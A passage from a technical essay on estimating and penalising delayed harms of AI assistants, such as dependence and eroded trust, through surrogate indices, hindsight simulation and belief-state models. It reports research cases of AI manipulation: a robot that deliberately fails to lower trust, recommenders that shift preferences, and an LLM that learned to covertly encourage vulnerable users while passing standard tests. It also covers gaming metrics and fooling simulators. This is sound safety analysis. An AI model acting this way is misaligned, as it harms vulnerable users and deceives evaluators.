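If a "one more thing" reply makes up 20% of all responses to a goodbye but 30% of those in histories that ended in dependence, the risk of dependence after that reply is 1.5 times the average. RELACE uses the model's own probabilities rather than observed frequencies, so for dependence it would partly measure the model's assumptions about the causes. The same concern applies to *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), in which a language model reads what followed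 an action and writes advice for next time.

### Predicting the late harm from early measures

All these methods need the outcome. A surrogate index replaces it with a forecast. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. In the older set, researchers know people's early measures $S$, their background $X$ and their eventual outcome $Y$. In the newer set, a trial, they know $S$, $X$ and which version $W$ each person received, but it is too soon to know $Y$. They calculate

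$$
\mu(s,x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid S=s,X=x]
$$

from the older data, and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. With random assignment, the estimated effect is

$$
\hat\tau=\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid W{=}1]-\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid W{=}0].
$$

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 earlier users had tried and failed to cut down by day 30. By day 90, 21% of these 500 were harmfully dependent, compared with 1% of the others. That makes 105 + 95, or 200 cases. In a trial of a new version, 3% of users report a failed attempt by day 30. At the same rates, the index predicts 63 + 97, or 160 cases per 10,000. The training cost therefore falls from 0.020 to 0.016 two months before anyone can observe the day-90 harm.

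Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, using data from three other places to build the index. Over nine years the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The index estimate from the first six quarters of data was 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index estimate was 1.1 points.

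If a trial compares versions of an assistant fairly, an early measure can stand in for a later harm under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same early measures and background, the version they used must not help predict their later harm. The second, comparability, is that the link between early measures and later harm must be the same in the trial as in the older data.

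These are strong assumptions, and the trial's early data can't confirm them. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption in the Riverside example, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points. Their test of comparability also found a small but statistically significant violation, although the final estimate was accurate. Kallus and Mao (2020) say in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions almost always fail in practice.

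### When attachment falls and dependence does not

Suppose a developer uses expressed attachment, such as telling the assistant "I love you", as the early measure. Of 10,000 earlier users, 1,000 had expressed attachment by day 30. Of those 1,000, 11% became dependent, compared with 1% of the rest, again making 200 cases in total. The developer then trains the assistant to respond coolly to endearments, and only 400 users still express attachment.

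| | Users | Cases the index predicts | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express attachment | 400 | 44 | 44 |
| Do not | 9,600 | 96 | 156 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 140 | 200 |

The index shows 60 fewer cases because some users have stopped expressing their feelings, but they still stay up all night with the assistant and nobody is better off. Surrogacy has failed because the risk for a user who expresses no attachment depends on the version, and is now 1.6% instead of 1%.

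Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, in which clicks predict purchases until a company introduces clickbait. They recommend using several early measures, so a developer could also measure lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down on use. However, *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index also fails if something unmeasured affects both the early measures and the outcome. Loneliness that predates use of the assistant could affect both. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some of these cases.

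The safest check is to follow up some of the trial's participants. If the developer surveys a random 2,000 users of the cooler version on day 90 and all of them answer, about 40 will be dependent, compared with the 28 predicted. Adding the gap of 0.6 percentage points to the forecast of 1.4% gives the true rate of 2%.

Online platforms have more experience with such forecasts, though mostly for predicting engagement and revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with 63-day results in 200 tests at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the forecasts identified only 65–79% of the changes that had a significant benefit on day 63. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a policy that optimised revenue over the first 1–6 months did not detectably beat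 the status quo, while estimates from a surrogate index soon matched actual 18-month revenue.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most of the experts agreed that a short-term benefit rarely turns into a long-term loss. The exceptions often involve quality, which is discouraging for measuring trust. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In a Facebook experiment, a group whose feeds had fewer protections against clickbait and similar content was more active after one month but less active after two years.

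The experts preferred indexes built from past long-term experiments to ones built from observational data, because people who are active early also differ in other ways. But few companies have enough long experiments, and an index built from one kind of change may give wrong predictions about another. The experts also warned that teams can game an index. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7, and then day 7 activity no longer predicts day 60 activity.

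An assistant's behaviour also continues after the early measurement, so measures from month 1 can't capture what it does to someone in month 3. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by using each period's measures to predict the next period's, though errors can build up along the chain of forecasts.

### Simulating the consequences before asking for feedback

Another approach keeps human feedback but changes what people know when they give it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates advice immediately is rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, which the assistant can influence by sounding optimistic. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating.

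Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit a user can expect when the world is in state $s$ and their own state of mind is $z$. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

$$
V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,[U(s,z)],\qquad
V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\,[U(s,z)].
$$

In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the user's beliefs $b$, which the conversation has shaped. In the hindsight value, it comes from the simulator's model of the world, $P$, which can be kept separate from what the assistant told the user. The simulator may be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about the facts.

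The researchers trained small, now long outdated models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They scored the customer's benefit as −1 if a purchase failed the customer's requirement, up to 1 if it met the requirement cheaply, and 0 if the customer bought nothing. In the shopping task with Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight produced an average rating of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model did the simulating.

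They then tested the shopping assistants, this time based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer would normally see only the first row, where the two assistants look equally good. Hindsight training also carried over to other tasks. On tests for made-up information, it raised average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

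This is good evidence that late information improves feedback, but a shopping mistake is much easier to simulate than dependence. The method works for shopping because the outcome depends on product features, which the researchers had written down separately from the conversation. Dependence is a change in the user's state of mind, $z$, and the conversation itself may cause it. A simulator would have to predict that change from the conversation, so the assistant could learn to write conversations that the simulator wrongly rates as harmless.

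The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps can change the difference between two policies by at most

$$
\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},
$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a 90-day simulation could still miss up to 40% of the largest possible difference, and a one-year simulation about 2.5%.

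Simulations are getting longer. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of a person's work and home life, including delayed consequences. It produced more meaningful storylines and fewer repeated actions than four simpler systems. This was a single simulation, and a believable story doesn't show that real people would become dependent at the same rate as simulated ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains on simulated engagement and describes its simulator as a useful proxy, not an oracle.

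*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies credit assignment to emotional support. A simulated user starts with three unmet needs for empathy, and a judge updates them after each reply. The distance $\phi$ measures how far the user is from having every need met, and the reward for each reply is the fall in that distance, $r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t$. The method also credits each reply with later progress in the same conversation. With Qwen3-32B, the score on a test of emotional support rose from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 when training used one score for the whole conversation. This improves credit assignment within a conversation, but the reward doesn't measure what happens outside it, so an assistant that met all of a lonely person's needs every night would get the highest score even if that person stopped calling friends.

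*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as real hindsight. If the user complains, the method recomputes how likely each word of the model's reply is given the complaint, and assigns blame to the words that become less likely. This needs no simulator, but it uses only the next message. Mitchell and colleagues call for preference datasets that cover longer periods, which researchers could also use to check simulators.

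### Harm that has not appeared yet

A user with no harm on day 30 may still be harmed by day 90. Advertisers have the same problem with people who click on an advert and buy the product weeks later. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) explains that these people look like non-buyers in the training data if the data is collected before they buy.

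The correction treats "no harm so far" as a mixture of two groups. Let $p$ be the chance that a user is harmed by day 90, and $S(e)$ the share of those harms that take longer than $e$ days to appear. Following the likelihood in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018),

$$
P(\text{no harm by day } e)=\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{never}}+\underbrace{p\,S(e)}_{\text{not yet}} .
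$$

In the running example, suppose 40 of the 200 cases of dependence appear by day 30, so $S(30)$ is 0.8. Of the 9,960 users who seem unharmed that day, 160 will become dependent. Their average risk is

$$
\frac{p\,S(30)}{1-p+p\,S(30)}=\frac{0.016}{0.996}\approx 1.6\%.
$$

A developer should therefore count each of them as 0.016 of a case, not as zero.

The same idea corrects an average when people joined at different times. Suppose 5,000 users have reached day 90 and another 5,000 have reached only day 30. The developer sees 100 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, or 1.2% overall. But only a fifth of the harm that appears by day 90 has appeared by day 30, so the second group counts as 1,000 fully observed users. Dividing 120 cases by 6,000 users gives the correct 2%. Someone who leaves on day 20 counts as observed for only 20 days, unless the developer follows up with them.

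The weak point is $S$, which has to come from earlier users. Suppose an update only delays the harm, so that 10% of cases appear by day 30 instead of 20%. The developer will see 20 cases among 10,000 users, divide by 0.2 and estimate 100, so the update will seem to have halved the harm when the true number is still 200. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) predicts the delay from the features of each user and item instead of assuming one curve for all. This helps with known differences between users, but until the late cases appear, it can't show how a new version changes the delay.

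### Other causes and other assistants

Illness, job loss and earlier vulnerability can also contribute to harm. A randomised trial can't show which of these explains one person's dependence, but calculating a training cost requires only the average effect of the assistant's behaviour.

Harm is harder to assign when a person uses several assistants, because their effects may combine. Suppose a person's risk of dependence is 1% with no assistant, 2% with either a work assistant or a companion app, and 6% with both. Together, the two products add 5 percentage points. If each company attributes the rise from 2% to 6% to its own product, the total is 8 points. If each company studies only people who use no other assistant, the total is 2 points. Splitting the combined effect equally, with 2.5 points for each product, is a reasonable way to assign responsibility.

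For training, a company should use the average effect on its own users, including those who also use other AI apps. If the work assistant adds 1 point for users without the companion app and 4 points for the 30% who have it, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9 points. A removal trial would measure this average without the company having to see users' conversations in other apps. The average would rise if more of the assistant's users got the companion app, even if the assistant stayed the same.

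### When an update replaces the model first

A company that updates its assistant every month will learn on day 90 about harm that three versions may have caused. Comparing its users with a group that kept the first version shows the effect of all the updates together, but not which one was responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem. The company could learn more by delaying each update for a random group of users, though the groups it compares would then be smaller.

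The late result also describes replies that the current model may no longer give. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, deals with rewards that arrive after training has moved on. The method trains on a quick estimate first, then adds a correction when the slow result arrives:

$$
\delta=w(\Delta)\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\right)\left(r_{\text{slow}}-r_{\text{fast}}\right).
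$$

Here $w(\Delta)$ is a weight for the delay, and the ratio is the new model's probability of giving reply $a$ divided by the old model's. Suppose the old model answered 30% of goodbyes with "one more thing" and the new model does so for 3%. If the early cost estimate for that reply was 0.02 and later evidence supports 0.05, the correction is about 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.003.

In a toy problem with three states and two actions, this method reduced the error in the learned policy by a factor of 47.9 compared with ignoring the late rewards. An alternative whose weights shrank quickly with delay reduced it by a factor of only 1.5, because it discarded most of the late signal. But the delays averaged 25 training steps, and Raj has not yet tested the method in a full training run of a language model.

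A harm measured after 90 days may come from a whole history of replies rather than one. To reweight that history exactly, the developer would have to take the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's for each reply, then multiply all the ratios together. If the new model is just 1% less likely to give each of 1,800 replies, the product is $0.99^{1800}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the history gets almost no weight. A more practical method is to attach the training cost to kinds of behaviour that the developer can recognise in any version of the model, such as delaying a goodbye or discouraging contact with friends. This assumes that a behaviour does about as much harm in a new model as in the old one, which the developer would have to check again with each major update.

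## Estimating trust and dependence as hidden states

Developers have to infer trust and dependence from what users do and write, because an assistant's logs don't record either one. Both also change as people use the assistant. Researchers call such properties hidden states. Treating dependence this way lets a developer combine a survey answer, a rise in use at night and a classifier's flag into a single probability that a user is dependent, then convert that probability into a training cost.

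### Updating a belief

The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the Markov decision process to cases where the system can't see the whole state. For dependence, it has these parts:

- $s$ is the hidden state, here whether the user is harmfully dependent.
- $a$ is the assistant's action.
- $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s$ becomes $s'$ after that action. It describes what the assistant does to the user.
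- $o$ is an observation, such as a message or a survey answer, and $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the chance of seeing it if the user is in state $s'$.
- $b(s)$ is the belief, the probability that the system currently gives to each state.

*Learning to Trust* (2025), a paper on agents that receive suggestions of varying reliability, gives the standard rule for updating the belief:

$$
b'(s')=\eta\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).
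$$

The sum predicts how the user may have changed since the last update. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to whichever state better explains the new evidence, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If the user's state hasn't changed between two pieces of evidence, the rule amounts to multiplying odds. In the running example, 2% of users are harmfully dependent, so a new user's odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Suppose the user's night use then rises, which is three times as likely among dependent users as among others. The odds become 0.061, a probability of 5.8%. If a classifier then flags one of their conversations, which is ten times as likely among dependent users, the odds become 0.61 and the probability 38%.

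The prediction step updates the estimate as time passes, before any new evidence arrives. Suppose that 0.2% of non-dependent users become dependent in an ordinary week, but 1% do if the assistant encourages them to confide in it instead of in their friends, and that 5% of dependent users recover in either case. A user with a 5.8% probability of being dependent then moves to 5.7% after an ordinary week and to 6.4% after a week of such encouragement. The difference, about 0.75 percentage points, is the expected harm from the assistant's behaviour that week. A developer could penalise the assistant for it immediately instead of waiting for a survey on day 90, but would need randomised trials to find the two rates.

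### One expected cost from several measures

The expected cost for a user is the cost of each state multiplied by its probability:

$$
\bar c(b)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,c(s).
$$

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses the same form for expected reward. If a harmfully dependent user costs 1 and anyone else costs 0, the user with a 38% probability of harmful dependence has an expected cost of 0.38. The developer can average the expected costs over all users and compare the result with the cost budget.

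Survey answers change the estimate in the same way, and they can lower it as well as raise it. Suppose the user whose estimate is 38% says they have never tried and failed to cut down. If 30% of dependent users and nearly all other users would say this, the estimate falls to about 16%. Missing replies also count as evidence. In the earlier survey example, a quarter of dependent users replied, compared with half of other users. A missing reply is 1.5 times as likely from a dependent user, so it raises a 2% estimate to 3%.

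These updates assume that each sign adds new information, but the signs often overlap. People who are awake at three in the morning tend to write more emotional messages whether or not they are dependent, so a classifier flag partly repeats what the night use already showed. If, among night users, the flag is only four times as likely for those who are dependent as for those who are not, the second update gives 20% instead of 38%.

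The table shows how this affects the total cost. In this invented population, night use rises for 60% of dependent users and 20% of others, and the classifier flags 50% of dependent users and 5% of others. The last column assumes the two signs are independent.

| Signs | Users | Actually dependent | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night use and a flag | 366 | 72 | 139.0 |
| Night use only | 1,714 | 48 | 53.5 |
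| Flag only | 224 | 28 | 20.7 |
| Neither | 7,696 | 52 | 41.1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 254.3 |

The estimated cost per user is 0.025 when the true cost is 0.020, and nearly all the overestimate comes from people who show both signs. A developer with a budget of 0.022 would wrongly conclude that the assistant had exceeded it.

Repeated flags from one classifier provide even more overlapping evidence, as with the novelist whose fiction kept triggering the attachment scale. Treating three of the flags above as independent would raise a 2% estimate to 95%. The safest remedy is to estimate the probability for each combination of signs from users with confirmed survey answers. This requires many cases, because two signs produce four combinations and seven produce 128. With few cases, a developer could merge signs that usually appear together and count them once.

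The action $a$ appears in $O(o\mid s',a)$ because the assistant can also change the signs directly, as it did in the example of expressed attachment. An estimator that ignores this may lower its estimates of dependence even though no user has become less dependent.

### Trust models built for robots

Much of the practical work on estimating trust as a hidden state comes from robotics. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) point out that most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which misses how trust strengthens or decays during it.

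One model that follows these changes is OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, built for people supervising a robot. It represents trust as a number $t$ between 0 and 1. At each step $k$, the model predicts a new average level of trust from the robot's performance $p$:

$$
\mu_k=t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1}).
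$$

The three weights $\omega$ describe how one person's trust drifts in general, how it responds to good performance and how it responds to a change in performance. The model then compares the prediction with what the person does. Taking control from the robot suggests low or falling trust, unless the person had another reason, such as a new destination. People could also press a button to report that their trust had risen or fallen, and they rated their trust on a scale after each session.

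Xu tested the model on 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. The model learned each person's weights from five sessions and predicted their trust ratings in the next five. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 every three seconds while the drone performed well. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure.

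OPTIMo's typical error across all participants was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. A simpler model that also learned separately from each person, using only the drone's failures, had an error of 0.32. But an older type of model that pooled everyone's data and used an extra measure of performance had an error of 0.14, so learning each person's weights was not always an advantage. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only a third of participants, though with five test ratings per person, a real correlation would often have gone undetected.

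OPTIMo can also revise its earlier estimates when later evidence arrives, which would be useful for measuring delayed harm. Suppose it estimated a 5.8% chance that a user was dependent on day 30, and a reliable survey finds that they are dependent on day 90. If 80% of people who are dependent on day 30 are still dependent on day 90, and 2% of people who are not dependent on day 30 are dependent by day 90, the estimate for day 30 rises to 71%. A developer could use revised estimates like this to find out which early signs were worth acting on.

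### A robot that fails on purpose

A system that estimates trust can also use the estimate to plan its actions. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm clearing a table that held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. The robot earned 3 points for moving the glass safely, lost 9 for dropping it, and scored 0 if the person stepped in.

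To learn how trust changes, the researchers first had 222 people watch videos of the robot and rate their trust after each object. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, and people with more trust lost more of it when the robot failed. A model in which trust affected people's choices fitted the data only slightly better than one that ignored trust, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

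They then compared two robots that never dropped anything. One ignored trust and reached for the glass first because it was worth the most. The other estimated people's trust as it worked, without seeing their questionnaire answers. It started with the bottles, which people let it take even when they trusted it little, and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, those with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people working with a real robot arm, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the order of the objects probably explains much of the benefit.

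The plan changed when Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten and allowed it to fail on purpose. They tested this plan only in simulation, not with people. The robot reached for the can first to see whether the simulated person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that the person trusted it too much and deliberately fumbled the bottles, so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass. This plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

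By the standard of calibrated trust, the robot has corrected the person's trust in its handling of glass, but it has also misled them about how well it handles bottles. The team's model can't represent that harm because it treats trust as a single number, a limitation they acknowledge. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but an assistant can tell the user that it is often wrong about tax law, so developers should penalise deliberate mistakes regardless of their effect on trust.

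In *ToP-ToM* (2023), a robot's planner also sometimes resorted to manipulative behaviour that damaged the robot's relationship with people in the long run. The planner used two models of how people behave when they distrust a robot. In one they ignore its advice, and in the other they do the opposite.

### Applying this to language models

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses the same framework for a different hidden state. It models a conversation as a POMDP in which the hidden state is what the user wants done, and the language model can infer this only from the user's messages. Intent is easier to check than dependence because the researchers write the simulated user's goals themselves.

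*Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines whether the trust people report after one decision predicts how they treat an AI's advice on the next. People are expected to reject correct advice when their trust is low and accept wrong advice when it is high. If they do, a short question about trust could supply some of the evidence for a hidden-state model, at least on tasks with a right answer.

A language model may not keep a good estimate of a user's trust or dependence, even if it has read the whole conversation. *Belief-State Engine* argues that a model responding to the raw history is not acting on a proper belief, and adds a separate component to calculate one. For dependence, this component's estimates would also be easier to test. If it gives each of 1,000 users about a 20% chance of being dependent, a survey of them should find about 200 who are.

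An estimator also has less evidence of users' trust with assistants than with robots. Xu's drone supervisors could show distrust within seconds by taking the controls, but people who lose trust in an assistant may just use it less.

### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

An assistant can also change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict such changes before a company releases a new system. They wrote it for recommenders, which choose posts or videos, but the steps could apply to an assistant:

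1. Collect records of what the current system showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's hidden preferences from those records. The preferences it infers must explain the person's next choice.
3. Use the model to simulate how preferences would change under the new system.
4. Compare those changes with ones that seem safe, and penalise the system for the difference.

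The researchers use two safe reference points. One is the person's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them random items, $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$, which stand in for natural change. If $\hat r_t(u)$ is how much preferences $u$ value the item chosen at step $t$, the new system maximises the total of

$$
\hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u^{\text{rnd}}_t),
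$$

where $u_t$ is what the person wants now and the weights $\nu$ set how much the other two count. A system then gains less by making someone want things that their earlier self would have disliked.

The team tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
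| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored highest on current preferences because it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Adding the penalty lowered that score by about 30% but made the recommender's choices far better by the other two standards.

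In practice, a company would have to train and judge its system with the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the model's estimate of the unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was still higher, at 15.15, compared with a true figure of 15.52. The learned model could therefore be used to pick the better system, but it badly understated the problems with the other one.

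The method also assumes that the developer knows how preferences lead to choices. This is a serious weakness when estimating dependence. A student who reinstalls an app he has deleted three times would appear to like it a great deal, because the model's only evidence is that he keeps choosing it.

### Whose preferences should count

Even perfect estimates would not settle which preferences an assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a version of the Markov decision process in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it.

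In their main example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Influencing him loses 100 points under his original preferences, and each later step gains 100 under his new ones. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. An assistant could gain reward in the same way by making someone want its company every night.

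Longer planning can also remove an incentive, such as the incentive to use clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but later reduces people's trust in the system, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. A developer who extends an assistant's training horizon to account for delayed harm should check for both effects.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds a fault in each.

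| What the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial preferences | It can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Preferences they would have had without it | It can't help them improve on those, and may still influence them |
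| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often it can do nothing at all |
| Preferences at the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Only what every possible set prefers to having no system | Often it can do nothing at all |

A separate cost for harmful dependence still involves this choice. It counts lost sleep, lost friends and failed attempts to stop even if the user is now content, which comes closest to choosing one set of preferences. This is defensible because most people would accept those standards before they started using an assistant, but it is still a judgement about what is good for them.

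Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the missing information is people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired by learning but resent one that somebody engineered. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticise the 2022 method for treating a random feed as the natural baseline, since it would penalise changes that people welcome.

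This argument applies well to dependence. The student's failed attempts to stop are evidence of a meta-preference against his own use, whereas a blind man who relies on an assistant all day may be entirely happy with that. A developer could ask new users what role they would like the assistant to have in their lives, then ask again months later. Someone who wanted help with coursework and now talks to the assistant until four in the morning could say whether they welcome the change.

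Ashton and Franklin admit that a system might learn to manipulate meta-preferences too, although these tend to be more stable. An answer the person gave before using the assistant is harder to manipulate, but holding them to it permanently would prevent them from changing their mind. The developer should keep both the earlier and later answers and look more closely when they conflict. The 2024 paper notes that its framework can't directly express preferences about being influenced, and suggests adding them.

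### Exploiting an estimate of dependence

A system that can estimate dependence can also exploit it. Suppose an assistant earns reward for each message a user sends. When a user says goodnight, a hook such as "one more thing" brings 10 extra messages from a dependent user and loses one from anybody else, who finds it annoying. If the assistant knows only that 2% of users are dependent, using the hook loses an average of 0.78 messages per goodbye. If it estimates a 38% chance that a particular user is dependent, the hook gains an average of 3.2. The hook increases expected reward for any user whose estimated chance is above about 9%, so the estimate gives the assistant an incentive to target the people it was supposed to protect.

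The developer could calculate the estimate separately from the model that talks to users and use it only to set the training cost. The assistant would then have no ready-made list of vulnerable people, but it may still be able to work out who they are.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small, now outdated model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave better feedback for sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The background descriptions of this minority suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model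 learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

The model learned to use clues in the text without being given an estimate of dependence, so withholding the estimate did not prevent this. The experiment made this easier than in real life, because the researchers wrote the clues into each user's description and designed the feedback to be exploitable. But an assistant that remembers months of conversations would have many more clues to learn from.

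A second response is to change what the assistant gains from a hook. If each hook used on a dependent user carries a penalty worth 12 messages, the assistant has a net loss of two messages' worth on that user and one on any other user, so no estimate of dependence makes the hook worthwhile. This removes the incentive whether the assistant receives the estimate or infers it, but only if the penalty is applied to the right users. If the developer's estimator recognises only one dependent user in ten, the average penalty for a hook on a dependent user is 1.2 messages against a gain of 10, so the assistant again benefits from exploiting dependent users.

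The 2024 paper on changing preferences argues that refusing to model influence is no solution, because systems affect people's preferences whether or not their developers intend it. The same argument applies to estimating dependence, which some people would prefer that nobody do. Results from Williams and colleagues support this argument. Their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

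Estimating each user's dependence can help auditors detect targeting that doesn't show up in an average. An assistant that uses a hook in about 1% of goodbyes might treat everyone alike, or it might use the hook in 30% of goodbyes from the 2% of users who are dependent and in 0.4% of goodbyes from the rest. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs the estimates to compare how the assistant treats users with high and low dependence.

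None of these replies would stop a company that wants to exploit its users, for example with the paywall that Wang and colleagues warn about. Keeping individual estimates away from marketing teams helps only if outsiders can check that the company does it.

Keeping the estimate from the assistant also prevents it from offering extra help to someone who seems to be losing control. A developer could let a separate safeguard offer a break or a link to support, in wording that people have written in advance and that training can't change. If the estimate were wrong, the user would see an unnecessary suggestion, but the assistant couldn't use the estimate to increase the number of messages.

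## Training against the cost without corrupting the measure

Once a developer can estimate how much harm an assistant causes, it can train the assistant to cause less. The usual method penalizes estimated harm and increases the penalty while the estimate is above a set limit. But training can also lower the estimate by making harm harder to detect, and a developer that has trained on its only measure may have no way to notice.

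### A price on harm

The price is a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. Dai and colleagues used one in *Safe RLHF* to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the standard form, which in this notation is

$$
\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-\alpha\bigr).
$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_C$ is its expected cost and $\alpha$ is the cost budget. For dependence, the training loop would have four steps:

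1. Measure the share of users who are dependent, $\hat J_C$.
2. Change the price to $\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-\alpha)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ sets how fast it moves.
3. Train the assistant to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Give the new version to users and return to step 1.

Suppose the budget is 2%, the developer measures 3%, the price is 10 and $\eta$ is 200. The new price is 10 + 200 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 12, so the assistant must now gain 12 units of reward to justify one more dependent user. Suppose a chattier style adds 0.11 to the average reward per user but makes another 1% of users dependent. At a price of 10, the added dependence subtracts 0.10 from that average, so training keeps the style. At a price of 12, it subtracts 0.12, so training drops the style.

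If the next measurement is 1.5%, the penalty weight falls to 11. With a fixed weight, training would push just as hard to lower the measure after the assistant had met its budget.

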